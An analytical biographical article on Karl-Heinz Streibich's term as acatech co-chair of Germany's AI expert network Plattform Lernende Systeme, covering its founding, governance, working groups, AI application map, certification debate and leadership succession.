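# Karl-Heinz Streibich as co-chair of Germany's Plattform Lernende Systeme

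## How the platform was founded and how it is organised

Karl-Heinz Streibich, a German software executive and former head of Software AG, co-chaired Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems") from 2018 to 2022. The platform is Germany's expert network on artificial intelligence (AI) and has about 200 members from research, business, government and civil society. As a president of acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, Streibich chaired it jointly with the federal research minister. The platform's first chairs, in 2017, were the minister Johanna Wanka and the acatech president Dieter Spath. Streibich, who did not found the platform, worked largely within the structure they had set up.

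In a short statement of purpose, *Selbstverständnis und Ziele der Plattform*, the platform's members define learning systems as machines, robots and software that carry out abstractly described tasks by learning from data, without anyone programming each step. This broad definition covers software that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis as well as a robot that supports rescue workers in a disaster area.

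### From an advisory forum to a platform

The platform goes back to the High-Tech Forum, a group of 20 senior people from business, research and society that advised the federal government and had followed the government's innovation strategy since early 2015. Eight expert forums worked under it on particular subjects. Henning Kagermann of acatech was spokesman of the one on autonomous systems. The imprint of that forum's interim report, the Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum autonome Systeme*, lists people from Siemens, the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the consumer-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest among the leaders of its working groups.

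The forum's experts called a system autonomous if it can reach a given goal and adapt to the situation without human control or detailed programming. They studied four settings where they expected such systems to matter most by 2030: factories, road and rail transport, the home, and places hostile to humans, such as the deep sea or a nuclear power station being demolished. Wanka received their interim report at the Hannover trade fair in 2016, and the final report was ready for the 2017 fair.

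In that final report, the Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme* asked the government to add autonomous systems to its list of "strategic future projects". It made eight recommendations for such a project. The first was an early and lasting public dialogue about the opportunities, limits and risks of the technology. The rest covered research on key technologies, expertise in machine learning, standards and certification, the legal framework, work and training, cooperation between science and industry, and data protection and IT security. None of the eight was to set up a standing network of experts, and the ministry still had to decide what form the project should take.

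It had decided by May 2017, when Wanka announced a project called "Lernende Systeme". The news service Auto-Medienportal reported in *Autonomes Fahren* (2017) that the first step would be an expert platform to improve cooperation between research and application. The new name shifted the subject a little. "Autonomous" describes how far a system can act without a person in control, while "learning" describes how it acquired its abilities. For example, diagnostic software that leaves every decision to the doctor is a learning system but hardly autonomous.

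Wanka's stated reason was that AI can improve people's lives if they use it properly, and that to do so they have to know what learning systems can do and where their weaknesses lie. She also thought Germany started from a strong position, with DFKI as the largest AI institute in the world by revenue and research staff. Auto-Medienportal reported that German companies held 1,596 of 2,309 patents on autonomous vehicles worldwide, almost 70 per cent. The forum's experts had given a lower share, 58 per cent of filings on autonomous driving since 2010. Both figures are about cars, so they are better evidence of the strength of the German motor industry than of German AI in general.

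"Industrie 4.0" is the German term for the digital networking of industrial production, and a platform of that name already brought companies and researchers together. The ministry presented Plattform Lernende Systeme as a second such platform, for the next stage of the digital transformation. In the platform's launch announcement, *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*, Wanka said that she expected changes as far-reaching as those of Industrie 4.0 and wanted to "consolidate our forces". She thought German research was already excellent and that it was time for the country to get more out of it. Spath wanted Germany to be "a leading provider and user" of learning systems for the benefit of people, with an open debate about the legal, ethical and social questions they raise.

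The launch announcement came out between May and October 2017. At a meeting the day before, five new members joined the steering committee, the platform's leading body, bringing it to ten members. The seven working groups were to start in October, and their heads met in Berlin on 8 January 2018 to present their first topics.

Accounts of who suggested the platform differ somewhat. A flyer of May 2018 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2018) credits the Autonomous Systems forum and acatech together, as does the platform's progress report, *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society* (2020). *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives*, on the platform's website, credits acatech alone. The difference matters little because the two bodies overlapped heavily. The forum's spokesman came from acatech, and acatech helped to publish the forum's interim report. The ministry was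 also building on a circle of people it already knew. Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI, who had led one of the forum's working groups, joined the platform's steering committee, and Jürgen Beyerer of the Fraunhofer research organisation, who had led another, became joint head of a platform working group.

### acatech and its two presidents

acatech advises government and the public on technology, and it needs both researchers and companies for that work. Its leadership reflected this. In Streibich's time the academy had two presidents at once, one from science and one from business. The arrangement was older than his presidency: in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Working life of the future* (2018), a report on a ministry event that February, both Kagermann, a former head of the software company SAP, and Spath, an engineering professor, have the title of president.

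Only one of acatech's two presidents co-chaired the platform at a time. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) described the platform in *Zur Forschungsförderung Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (December 2018) and called Streibich one of the two presidents. Spath, the first to hold the co-chair, came from science and Streibich came from business, so the role was not tied to either the science or the business presidency.

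### The steering committee

The research ministry appointed every member of the steering committee (in German, *Lenkungskreis*), according to a note by Plattform Lernende Systeme in one of the committee's papers. *Lernende Systeme*, acatech's description of the project, states that the committee sets the platform's strategic direction and determines the issues it addresses. The committee held its seventeenth session on 22 June 2026 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026), so it has met about twice a year since the founding. At that frequency it can choose subjects and react to results, but it can't run a network of 200 experts, so the working groups and the office do the detailed work.

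The ministry has strong control over the committee because it picks the members and the minister is one of the two chairs. Yet one of the seven goals in the platform's statement of purpose is to bring different perspectives together as an "independent broker". This can only mean independence from any single company, discipline or interest group, not from the government. Another goal is to position Germany as a leading supplier of the technology, so the platform was never neutral about whether learning systems should succeed. Its members were to discuss how Germany should build and use them.

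The ten members of 2017 show whose views the ministry wanted at the top. Besides the two chairs there were five people from companies:

- Reinhard Ploss, chief executive of the chipmaker Infineon
- Elmar Degenhart, chief executive of the car-parts supplier Continental
- Frank Riemensperger, head of the consultancy Accenture in Germany
- Ralf Klinkenberg, co-founder of the software firm RapidMiner
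- Hanna Köpcke, founder and technical head of the software firm Webdata Solutions

Research had three seats, held by Fraunhofer president Reimund Neugebauer, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology president Holger Hanselka, and Wahlster, who ran DFKI. This count slightly overstates the presence of pure research, because DFKI is a public-private partnership with industrial firms among its shareholders.

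Nobody on the list of ten came from ethics, although in the same announcement Spath had promised a debate on ethical questions. In April 2018, before Streibich arrived, Regina Ammicht Quinn joined the committee with responsibility for law and ethics. She was the spokeswoman of IZEW, the ethics centre of the University of Tübingen. IZEW reported her appointment in *Prof. Dr. Regina Ammicht Quinn became part of the steering comittee* (2018).

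A longer list on acatech's page has twelve names: the two chairs, seven people from companies, two from research and Ammicht Quinn. It is undated and seems to mix entries from different years, since it lists Streibich as co-chair but already as a former president of acatech, so it is less reliable than the 2017 list. Business has the most seats on both lists. Neither includes a trade unionist or a consumer advocate, whereas a man from Stiftung Warentest had led a working group in the earlier forum. Civil society was represented one level down, among the 200 experts.

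### The working groups and the managing office

Four of the seven working groups deal with themes common to all uses of learning systems, and the other three deal with particular fields of application. The table lists them in that order, with the heads and first topics that Plattform Lernende Systeme published in *Designing AI* after the Berlin meeting.

| Working group | Heads, January 2018 | First topics |
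|---|---|---|
| Technological Enablers and Data Science | Katharina Morik, Volker Markl | Strengths and weaknesses of German AI research; needs in training and future research |
| Future of Work and Human-Machine Interaction | Elisabeth André, Wilhelm Bauer | How learning systems change work; people-focused cooperation with machines |
| IT Security, Privacy, Legal and Ethical Framework | Jörn Müller-Quade, Eric Hilgendorf | Liability, data privacy, non-discrimination, IT security |
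| Business Model Innovations | Susanne Boll-Westermann, Uwe Riss | New business models and customer relations |
| Mobility and Intelligent Transport Systems | Christoph Peylo, Tobias Hesse | Better-connected, safer and more comfortable transport |
| Health Care, Medical Technology, Care | Klemens Budde | Patient data, digital assistance, public acceptance, data protection |
| Hostile-to-Life Environments | Jürgen Beyerer, Frank Kirchner | Requirements for systems that work under extreme conditions |

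The fourth group later became "Innovation, business models and processes". Two of the forum's four settings, transport and hostile environments, each got their own group, while factories and the home did not. Factories were probably left out because they already had the Industrie 4.0 platform. Health care also got a group, although it had not been one of the forum's settings.

Some of the groups had practical questions to answer. The health group, for instance, was to look at how linking patients' data could help medical research and diagnosis, and at assistance systems that might relieve nursing staff. The legal and ethical group had the most open brief. According to the 2018 flyer, it was to ask who is liable when a system causes harm and what it means morally to hand human control over to machines.

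The managing office, staffed at acatech with premises in Munich and Berlin, coordinates the work of the groups and the committee and answers enquiries from companies, politicians and the press. This gives acatech a larger part in the platform than its one seat at the head of the committee would suggest, because people at the academy organise the day-to-day work even as ministers and presidents change.

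### How a topic becomes a paper

Under the platform's rules, the steering committee chooses the topics for the working groups. Each group brings together people from different disciplines and industries. They develop application scenarios, which describe how a learning system might work in a concrete situation, and derive recommendations, guidelines or roadmaps from them. The platform then publishes the results. *Retten, schützen, erkunden* ("Rescue, protect, explore"), the platform's report on hostile environments, is one example.

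In practice the division was looser. The heads of the groups themselves presented the topics they meant to examine at the Berlin meeting of January 2018, so the groups had considerable say within the steering committee's general direction. They also found at once that many questions concerned more than one group, and they planned joint scenarios to address them. Steering committee members sometimes wrote papers themselves, such as the platform's position paper on resilience and digital sovereignty.

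Certification is the easiest topic to trace. It means that a recognised body checks whether an AI system meets set requirements, for example on safety and the law. Before the platform existed, the Autonomous Systems forum called for a review of certification procedures in its fourth recommendation of 2017, because the existing ones were not designed for machines that work without a human operator. The platform later held a round table with the most important organisations working on AI certification in Germany, and a short "impulse paper" on the technical, legal and ethical requirements followed. The steering committee also discussed the subject and concluded, as acatech reported, that certifying secure and trustworthy AI could give German suppliers an important advantage over competitors from the United States and China. The forum's experts had treated certification mainly as a matter of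 safety, compatibility and legal compliance, while the committee, most of whose members came from business, also saw it as a selling point.

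## How Streibich became co-chair and what the role involved

Streibich became one of acatech's two presidents in May 2018. Between August and October of that year, he replaced Dieter Spath as co-chair of the platform, alongside the new research minister, Anja Karliczek.

### From Software AG to acatech

Streibich, born in 1952, trained as a communications engineer and spent most of his career managing IT companies. He joined Daimler-Benz in 1989, later became deputy chief executive of the IT services company T-Systems, and from 2003 ran Software AG, which makes business software.

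On 8 May 2018 he took over the acatech presidency from Henning Kagermann, who had served two terms over almost nine years. Chancellor Angela Merkel introduced the handover in Berlin, as acatech reported in *Angela Merkel pledges to continue the Innovation Dialogues and expand the NPE* (2018). She cited AI as an example of why the government still needed regular talks with industry and science, saying that Germany had once been among the leaders but had "fallen behind" in putting the technology to widespread use. Spath praised Streibich as an early pioneer of Industrie 4.0 who had applied many of acatech's ideas at Software AG. Streibich, who was to stay at the company until the end of July, said his chief mission, like Kagermann's, would be to position Germany in the digital world with a focus on pragmatic solutions.

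Streibich's new post did not automatically make him co-chair of the platform. Kagermann had been spokesman of the forum that led to the platform, but the platform's co-chair was Spath, who kept both his posts for the time being. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Putting AI centre stage*, the programme for the CEBIT computer fair, still listed Spath as co-chair for an event on 11 June.

The platform announced in the undated *Change to joint leadership* that Streibich would join Karliczek "with immediate effect". The handover took place after July 2018, since the announcement refers to his time at Software AG as past, and no later than 30 October, when he attended a steering committee meeting as co-chair. A paper that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages finished on 3 December also named him and Karliczek as the committee's chairs. The platform gave no reason for Spath's withdrawal,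 and he remained a president of acatech. Karliczek had also succeeded Johanna Wanka at the ministry, so by autumn 2018 both founding chairs had been replaced.

### The remit of "business expert"

Plattform Lernende Systeme introduced Streibich as a pioneer of digital business. It noted that he had led Software AG and set up an open Industrie 4.0 platform there (presumably software for networked factories, not the expert network of that name). He also sat on the executive committee of Bitkom, the trade association of the German digital industry, and had worked for several years on the chancellor's national IT summit, a regular meeting of government and industry on digital policy. These credentials show that the platform wanted him for his experience in business and with government. None of them concerned AI research or ethics, but this mattered little because the committee also included the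 head of DFKI and an ethicist.

As co-chair, Streibich was the platform's "business expert" under what the announcement calls a "division of responsibilities". The platform did not explain who shared these responsibilities. It may have meant acatech's two presidents, with Spath responsible for science and Streibich for business, although the post of co-chair was not tied to either field. It may also have meant the steering committee, whose members each represent a subject or an industry, as Regina Ammicht Quinn did for law and ethics. In either case, Streibich was probably expected to bring a business perspective but given no extra powers, since the committee decides on strategy as a body. The role suited him, as he also sat on the supervisory boards of Deutsche Telekom and Siemens Healthineers while he was co-chair.

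His publicly visible work as co-chair was leading committee meetings with the minister and speaking for the platform, mostly through quotations in its press releases. These quotations are good evidence of positions he was willing to put his name to, but weaker evidence that the ideas began with him, since press offices often help to draft such statements.

### The meeting of 30 October 2018

The earliest record of Streibich as co-chair is from the steering committee's fourth meeting, held in Berlin on 30 October 2018. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the members decided to take the debate about AI to a wider public. They reasoned that AI raises legal, ethical and security questions that researchers, companies and politicians should not settle alone, and that other people can join the debate only if they have a basic idea of what AI does. The platform therefore planned to show its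 application scenarios at the federal government's Digital Summit in December, together with first recommendations on how to deal with the risks.

Bernd Leukert of SAP's management board attended for the first time. He replaced Tanja Rückert, who had moved to Bosch and stayed on the committee to represent that company.

The committee made the decision, which followed a direction the government had set in the summer. Streibich and Karliczek discussed the platform's course with the other members, but there is no evidence that either of them proposed the decision.

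### The platform's task in the federal AI strategy

The other main item on the agenda was the federal AI strategy, which the government was about to publish. The platform's place in the strategy was largely settled before Streibich became co-chair. The cabinet had adopted the strategy's key points on 18 July. A week later, the platform reported in *Platform supports German Federal Government's AI strategy* that the government planned to use it to bring politics, science, business and society together.

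About 140 experts then advised the government in six specialist forums. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *The German federal government's AI strategy*, 19 members of the platform took part, roughly one in seven of the experts. The steering committee gave its own advice on the content at the October meeting, only weeks before publication. That was probably too late to change much, so any influence the platform had on the text more likely came through the forums.

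The ministries of research, economics and labour jointly wrote the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) and planned to spend around €3 billion on it by 2025. In the chapter on research, the platform was to "intensify its work" and advise on cooperation in research and development, with practical recommendations on which developments business and society would prefer. In the chapter on public dialogue, the government promised to develop the platform into an "Artificial Intelligence Platform" where government, science and business would talk with civil society.

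The strategy included a plan for the platform to create working groups on particular themes, although its seven groups had already been at work for about a year. The more important demand was for the platform's structures to become more representative and give people more ways to take part. The steering committee was an obvious place to begin because companies held most of its seats.

Participation was also a point of dispute. In the government's public consultation, civil society groups had opposed publicity meant only to make people accept AI, and wanted a part in shaping it. Streibich's comment on the day the government finalised the strategy was closer to seeking acceptance than to offering people that role. He supported the call for data pools, but warned that patients would contribute their data only if they were certain that it was secure and that medical AI would benefit their health.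 He argued that people would "gain confidence in this technology" and use it only through an open dialogue with all groups in society. He wanted the risks discussed, which went beyond advertising, but he treated dialogue mainly as a way to build trust and did not raise the possibility that people might hear the arguments and reject an application.

The federal government reported on progress twice in 2019. In September, its *Fortschrittsbericht zur Hightech-Strategie 2025* (2019), a report on its wider research and innovation strategy, described the platform as the body that organises the exchange between interest groups. It gave the platform's term as five years from the end of 2017 and listed application scenarios, publications and a map of AI applications among the first results.

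The promised conversion into an AI platform was slower. In November 2019, the Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019) still listed it as something the government "will" do, in nearly the same words as the strategy a year before. It is hard to tell what the conversion was meant to involve, because the platform had been calling itself "Germany's platform for artificial intelligence" since at least July 2018 and the interim report contains no new rules on membership.

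### The map of AI applications

The map began as a line in the strategy. In 2018, most small and medium-sized German companies had no experience with AI, sometimes even in industries where competitors already used it. The German Federal Government thought good examples might encourage them, so it promised a map of "interesting examples of AI applications" and set the Digital Summit as the date for the first version. The passage about the map does not mention the platform.

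The map went online shortly before the summit opened in Nuremberg on 3 December. The strategy had appeared only the month before, so work on the map had almost certainly begun before the strategy came out. Plattform Lernende Systeme reported that it had created the map with the economics ministry and had thereby met one of the strategy's requirements. The Bundesregierung credited the research and economics ministries with launching the map, and the platform with maintaining and developing it. These accounts differ slightly, but they can both be right if the ministries wanted the map and the platform built it.

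At the summit, members of the platform argued that AI could increase growth and improve quality of life. Frank Riemensperger of Accenture suggested that AI could raise Germany's annual growth from 1.4 to 3 per cent. Hans Dietl of the prosthetics maker Otto Bock described artificial hands that use AI to interpret signals from the wearer's body. When the organisers polled the audience, most chose higher productivity and efficiency as AI's main benefit.

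In the platform's account of the day, Streibich said Germany was starting from a good position among its competitors, with leading companies in every sector and the means for outstanding research. He saw its key asset as the "industrial data and domain knowledge of industrial companies". Domain knowledge here means what people in an industry know about their own machines and processes. A pump manufacturer, for example, may have years of sensor readings from its pumps, and engineers who know which readings tend to come before a breakdown. With both, it can build a learning system that predicts when a pump will need repair, whereas a software company from outside the industry would have neither the data nor the knowledge.

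This is a reasonable argument about potential, but a company can't always use the data it owns. One manufacturer may have too few breakdowns on file for a system to learn from, and it has good reason not to show its readings to competitors. The strategy included a promise to address this problem by making data partnerships between companies easier under competition law. Merkel's complaint in May had also been about the use of AI, and Streibich did not address it in his list of strengths. He came closer to the difficulty in July 2020, when he said in acatech's *AI in Germany* that smaller companies would be left behind unless they saw the benefits of digitisation, and that they also needed access to data in "secure open data spaces", where companies could exchange it under shared rules.

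The map grew quickly after the summit. *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2019), a press release from May 2019, announced that the platform had added research institutions. In it, Streibich said that Germany had been good at AI research for years and now had to bring it up to the top international level and get the results into business. He said the map would lay the basis for that transfer by showing who was researching what. This purpose was broader than the strategy's, which was to inspire companies with examples. However, Streibich was speaking for the platform, and there is no sign that he had proposed either the map or its extension.

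| Date | AI applications | Research institutions | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | over 500 | about 90 | Research institutions |
| Late 2019 | about 650 | about 150 | Strategies of the federal states, transfer centres |
| July 2020 | almost 800 | almost 200 | English version |

These totals are poor evidence of how common AI was in German business. Companies, institutes and universities could submit their own projects through an online questionnaire, and the map included systems still in development as well as those in use. Part of the growth may have come from more people hearing about the map. The strategy provided for a separate, regular survey of how many companies used AI.

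The extension of late 2019 did the most for the smaller companies the government had in mind. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a new section of the map showed them where to find advice nearby. The places listed included centres set up by the economics ministry, which were hiring "AI trainers" to advise small and medium-sized firms. The Bundesregierung counted 33 such trainers at work in 2019, when it had planned for at least 20. The manager of a small factory could now look up an application from the same industry, filter the results by region, and find someone to ask about it.

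## The agenda under Streibich and his views on AI

Two years after Streibich became co-chair, Plattform Lernende Systeme's steering committee set out its view of what Germany should do with AI in a position paper, *Securing the future with AI*, published on 16 November 2020. The committee then had 14 members, eight of them from companies, and all but one added a short statement under their own name. Readers can therefore distinguish Streibich's own argument from the joint text, which he supported but which staff of the managing office edited. In December, Plattform Lernende Systeme published a progress report on its first three years, for which he and the minister, Anja Karliczek, each wrote a foreword.

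### What AI could and could not do in the pandemic

The committee based its case on the coronavirus pandemic. It pointed out that machine learning can help researchers find drug and vaccine candidates sooner by comparing many millions of molecules. Companies can use AI to monitor machines remotely and plan repairs before a breakdown. Ralf Klinkenberg of RapidMiner added that AI systems can predict which suppliers or transport routes are likely to fail and suggest alternatives. In hospitals, robots that fetch and carry for nurses can reduce avoidable contacts.

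The committee also acknowledged AI's limits. A learning system needs data from situations like the one it has to handle, and such data hardly exist for a sudden crisis. AI was also of little use where records were missing, wrong or unstructured, or where networks could not carry the data. The lack of comparable data is a serious problem for a paper about coping with crises, because there is less to learn from when a crisis is less like earlier ones.

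Its answer was "hybrid" AI, which combines learning from data with knowledge of causes. A hybrid system for monitoring pumps, for example, would use the physics of the machine as well as sensor readings, so it might recognise a fault that had never occurred before. Wolfgang Wahlster of DFKI expected the next generation of systems to draw much of this knowledge automatically from textbooks and manuals. The committee thought Germany had a decisive advantage in hybrid AI because its smaller manufacturers had built up engineering knowledge over decades. It gave little support for this, citing Wahlster, one of its own members, who had made the case in a newspaper that September. It also gave no figures on how much AI had helped during the pandemic.

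### Sovereignty, data and skills

The committee believed the pandemic had also shown how much Europe depended on foreign suppliers, so it linked two aims, resilience and digital sovereignty. Resilience is the ability to prepare for sudden harmful events, ward them off where possible and recover quickly from those that still happen. Digital sovereignty is the freedom of individuals, companies and governments to decide how to shape the digital transformation. For this they need suitable data and technology, the skills to assess and use them, and a European single market in which new products can grow.

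The committee asked for "control and/or access" to data and technology. It is unclear whether the committee would have called a German company sovereign if that company rented computing power from an American provider. The company would have access without control, and the provider could cut it off in a dispute. The committee rejected isolation, but wanted Europe to maintain its own abilities and avoid one-sided dependence. It also wanted someone to define which technologies are critical for prosperity and for the state's ability to act, but did not list them.

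Wahlster was more definite in an interview for the progress report. He thought it was no longer worth investing heavily in AI for online shopping, because Germany could not catch up with companies like Amazon and Alibaba. He preferred to concentrate on industrial AI, where he estimated that Germany led China and the United States by two to three years. He did not say how he arrived at that figure.

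The main practical proposal was to create large, secure data spaces, which Streibich had also called for that July. The committee's models included GAIA-X, a Franco-German project for a European data infrastructure, and it gave mobility as an example of a first field. It wanted the cloud computing behind these data spaces to be spread over many places to make them more resilient, since another data centre could take over if one failed. The committee also asked for an "AI Space", where smaller companies could find research results as ready-made services and develop new services with scientists.

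A data space works only if companies put data into it, and Plattform Lernende Systeme acknowledged in the progress report that German companies were less willing to share data than those in some other countries. One of its case studies describes a partial solution. The company Relayr uses sensors built into factory machines to predict breakdowns. Its software can evaluate the readings at the machine itself and classify the machine's behaviour as typical or untypical. These results let Relayr warn the factory in time without revealing how the factory makes its products, but they give other companies little to train their own systems on.

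Klaus Heine, a professor of legal economics in Rotterdam and a member of the platform's legal and ethical working group, made a far more radical suggestion. In his article for the progress report, he proposed considering whether an independent European institution should own data and grant rights to use the data according to risk, ethical standards and privacy. His model was Euratom, the European nuclear energy authority, which by his account owns all fissile material in the EU and lets companies use it if they meet certain conditions. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Euratom can take fuel rods away from a company that mishandles them, but a company that loses its right to some data may still have a copy or a system already trained on that data. The committee's position paper contains no comparable proposal.

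Heine also criticised the federal AI strategy and the European strategy it is part of. He wrote that both put people at the centre, but that it was unclear what this meant for competition with the United States and China. In the same publication, the managing office introduced an article by Katharina Morik, joint head of the technology working group, by asking how Germany could advance in the "global race for technology leadership". Heine doubted that Europe would easily catch up in applying AI, but thought it could lead on the law, for instance on liability and competition. He was a member of the platform, so not an independent critic, and he objected to the strategies rather than to the platform or Streibich.

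The committee wanted staff in companies and public offices to be able to evaluate, check and apply AI systems. Employers would first find out which skills their staff lacked and then train them, with help from schools, universities and practical learning laboratories. The committee also wanted to connect the government's AI research centres more closely with industry. Morik warned that Germany could not compete with China and the United States on temporary project funding alone. The government already planned to fund five university-based centres permanently from 2022 if they passed a scientific review, and in December 2020 the cabinet raised planned spending on AI up to 2025 from three to five billion euros.

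### Certification, from working group to committee

The committee's proposals on certification came largely from two working groups, one on law and ethics and one on technology. The media ethicist Jessica Heesen and five co-authors set out the problem in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (2020), which the University of Tübingen announced on 28 April in *Certification of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They explained that the usual tests do not fit because some learning systems keep changing while in use, and even a "frozen" one can go wrong when its surroundings change. The systems' results rest on statistical correlations and are often hard to trace. There were also hardly any recognised standards concrete enough to test an AI system against.

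They nevertheless favoured certification, because it could build trust and help buyers compare products, but they warned that it would not solve every problem. They also wrote that procedures should guarantee certain standards while avoiding over-regulation and allowing innovation. According to a note in the paper, such discussion papers give the opinions of individual authors, not those of the platform. Less than seven months later, the steering committee used almost the same sentence about standards and over-regulation in its position paper, so the six experts' opinion became the position of a body co-chaired by a federal minister.

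The second contribution was a longer white paper of November 2020, *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, by Heesen, Müller-Quade, Wrobel and others. They proposed basing the degree of regulation on a system's "criticality" in a particular use, which depends on how badly the system could harm people's lives or legal rights and how much choice people have about using it. The committee adopted this test, citing the white paper before it had appeared. The committee listed the possible responses in order of severity: no regulation, voluntary commitments and seals of approval, certification or licensing, and finally a ban.

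The committee did not, however, say how critical a system must be before it needs a certificate. Wahlster described only the extremes: he saw no sense in certifying "every chatbot that recommends cooking recipes", and wanted to forbid autonomous weapons that select their own victims. The difficult cases fall between these. Software that sorts job applications can discriminate, and applicants usually can't avoid it, so it rates high on both potential harm and lack of choice. A health app is harder to place, because a wrong answer could do serious harm but people choose freely whether to use it, and the committee gave no rule for weighing harm against choice. Heesen and colleagues thought that settling when certification is necessary would take both empirical research and a debate about values. In December the progress report announced another paper on the subject.

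The committee left out the experts' warning that certification could make it harder for start-ups and smaller companies to enter the market. It mentioned only that common standards could open international markets to these companies. Six of the committee's eight company members came from large firms, which can more easily afford testing, though there is no evidence that this explains the omission. The committee also left out the shortage of usable standards, and praised Germany as the first country to present a comprehensive analysis of which standards existed and which were needed.

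Some outside the platform had doubts too. In *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?*, Leonie Beining (2020) argued that AI develops so fast that technical standards may soon be out of date. She also argued that technical requirements are difficult to write and check for systems that work with probabilities, and that the effects of these systems depend on the social setting. She wanted to clarify first which areas could be left to voluntary self-regulation. She was writing about AI standards in general, not about the platform or Streibich.

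The working groups partly answered this. Heesen and colleagues proposed certifying systems before they go on sale, regularly retesting those that keep learning, and testing more thoroughly where criticality is higher. Retesting helps when a system changes but not when the standard is obsolete, so they also wanted testing bodies to work closely with research institutes. They could not fully answer Beining's question about self-regulation without the missing threshold.

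### Streibich on judgement, trust and benefit

Streibich's statement in the position paper was about society, although the platform had introduced him as its business expert. He argued that new technologies become relevant only if people can assess their opportunities and risks. Society therefore has to be involved while a field is still taking shape, and the discussion has to be balanced. He believed that people can come to trust and accept AI once they understand it, and that this was the only way to get its benefits safely and in the public interest.

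Streibich wanted people to be able to accept and shape the use of a technology or "reject it in an informed way". The German original, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Zukunftsfähigkeit mit KI sichern*, is just as clear, and the platform's press release, *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020), also quotes the wording. His comment on the federal strategy two years earlier did not mention rejection.

In his foreword to the progress report a month later, he used nearly the same sentence but ended it at "accept and shape". This is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because two members of the managing office worked on both publications and one of them may have shortened the text. He also wrote there that society must keep discussing "what changes we want to accept" for AI, which leaves some room for refusal.

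More importantly, neither text explains how rejection would work. An individual can decline to use a system, but a society would need something like the ban on the committee's list, and the committee did not describe how citizens could bring one about. In its section on skills, the committee even treats knowledge about AI partly as a way to gain acceptance.

Understanding AI is also less certain to lead to trust than Streibich suggested. The working group on law and ethics had published a white paper on discrimination by AI in 2019. One of its examples was software that predicts reoffending differently for people of different ethnic origins. Someone who learns about such cases may well trust AI less, and with good reason. Regina Ammicht Quinn, the committee's ethicist, was more careful than Streibich. She distinguished trust from trustworthiness and wrote that developers must first make a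 system trustworthy, after which it "can engender trust".

People trust many things they do not understand. Most patients can't judge the chemistry of a medicine, so they rely on the authority that approved it. Certification is meant to work similarly. The April paper by Heesen and others recommended it partly because users often lack the expertise to judge an AI system. The committee was therefore counting on independent checks as well as public understanding. Streibich's claim that understanding is the only way is more convincing if understanding includes knowing who has checked a system and for what.

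In the foreword he returned to his 2018 example of patients who share their data only if they expect this to be safe and useful. AI can improve diagnoses, he wrote, but developers need a solid base of data to train it on. Without patients' trust, therefore, developers cannot build a system that benefits them. This creates a circular problem, because patients want to see a benefit before they share their data, and developers need the data to produce one.

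To make medical AI more secure, Plattform Lernende Systeme called in an April 2020 paper for independent bodies to certify it and for controls that let only authorised people access sensitive data. Neither measure proves that a system helps patients. To show that, someone has to be the first to test one, perhaps with data that patients have already agreed to share for research, and publish the results.

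### The risks in the two documents

The position paper covers risk mainly in its passages on trustworthy AI and certification, which discuss data protection, discrimination, liability, and protection against failure and manipulation. The progress report is more detailed because it describes papers the working groups had published or were planning.

| Risk | Work of the groups, as of December 2020 |
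|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | White paper on criminals who use AI and on manipulation of AI systems (April 2019) |
| Discrimination | White paper on its causes, its forms and possible solutions (July 2019) |
| Changes to work | White papers on training and working conditions (July 2019), on dividing tasks between people and AI (June 2020) and on introducing AI in companies (November 2020) |
| Liability | Planned study of a fictitious court case, to find out whether existing law is sufficient |
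| Misuse of robots | Planned work on built-in rules that limit what a robot may do, and where it may act alone |

On security, Jörn Müller-Quade, joint head of the legal and ethical group, recommended the method of cryptography, his own field, rather than an arms race with attackers who use AI. In this method, engineers define what a system has to protect, state their assumptions openly, and prove that any successful attacker must violate one of those assumptions. He thought developers should do this wherever possible as AI systems become more powerful.

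The two documents differ most on work. The working group on the subject included members from the trade unions IG Metall and ver.di and the union federation DGB, and one of its questions was how AI affects the labour market and the intensity of work. In June 2020 the group published criteria for dividing tasks between people and AI in the interest of employees, which Plattform Lernende Systeme announced in *Kriterien für KI im Unternehmen* (2020). The steering committee, which had no trade unionists, discussed work almost entirely as a matter of skills and did not mention job losses.

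Neither document discusses AI that escapes human control or AI that could match people at most kinds of task. The committee came closest when it listed human oversight among the requirements for trustworthy systems. The working group on hostile environments also planned a paper on how much autonomy a robot should have, and wanted operators to be able to change it during a mission. Both ideas concern people's authority over individual machines doing specific jobs.

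This fits the platform's view of the technology. In the 2020 progress report, Plattform Lernende Systeme classed every AI system that engineers could then build as "weak AI", meaning that it solves problems in limited contexts such as speech or image recognition. Since then, single general-purpose models have learned to write software, prove mathematical theorems and work through long tasks largely on their own. This makes the committee's test for certification harder to apply, because criticality depends on what people use a system for, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't know all its uses in advance.

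## The handover in 2022 and the platform since

On 25 March 2022, acatech (2022) announced that its executive board had elected Reinhard Ploss to succeed Streibich as one of the academy's two presidents. Ploss, who was due to step down as chief executive of Infineon on 31 March, had been on the platform's steering committee since its founding year. He also succeeded Streibich as the platform's co-chair.

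acatech did not mention the co-chair in its announcement, so there is no exact date for that part of the handover. Ploss most likely took over both posts together, because the research minister and an acatech president have led the platform since 2017, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025). The Munich research institute fortiss named him and the new minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, as chairs in *New AG dual leadership at platform Lernende Systeme*, an undated notice from the platform's fifth year.

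| Co-chair from acatech | Period | Research minister as co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Karl-Heinz Streibich | 2018 to spring 2022 | Anja Karliczek, then probably Bettina Stark-Watzinger |
| Reinhard Ploss | Spring to December 2022 | Bettina Stark-Watzinger |
| Jan Wörner | About December 2022 to June 2025 | Bettina Stark-Watzinger |
| Claudia Eckert | Since 1 July 2025 | Dorothee Bär |

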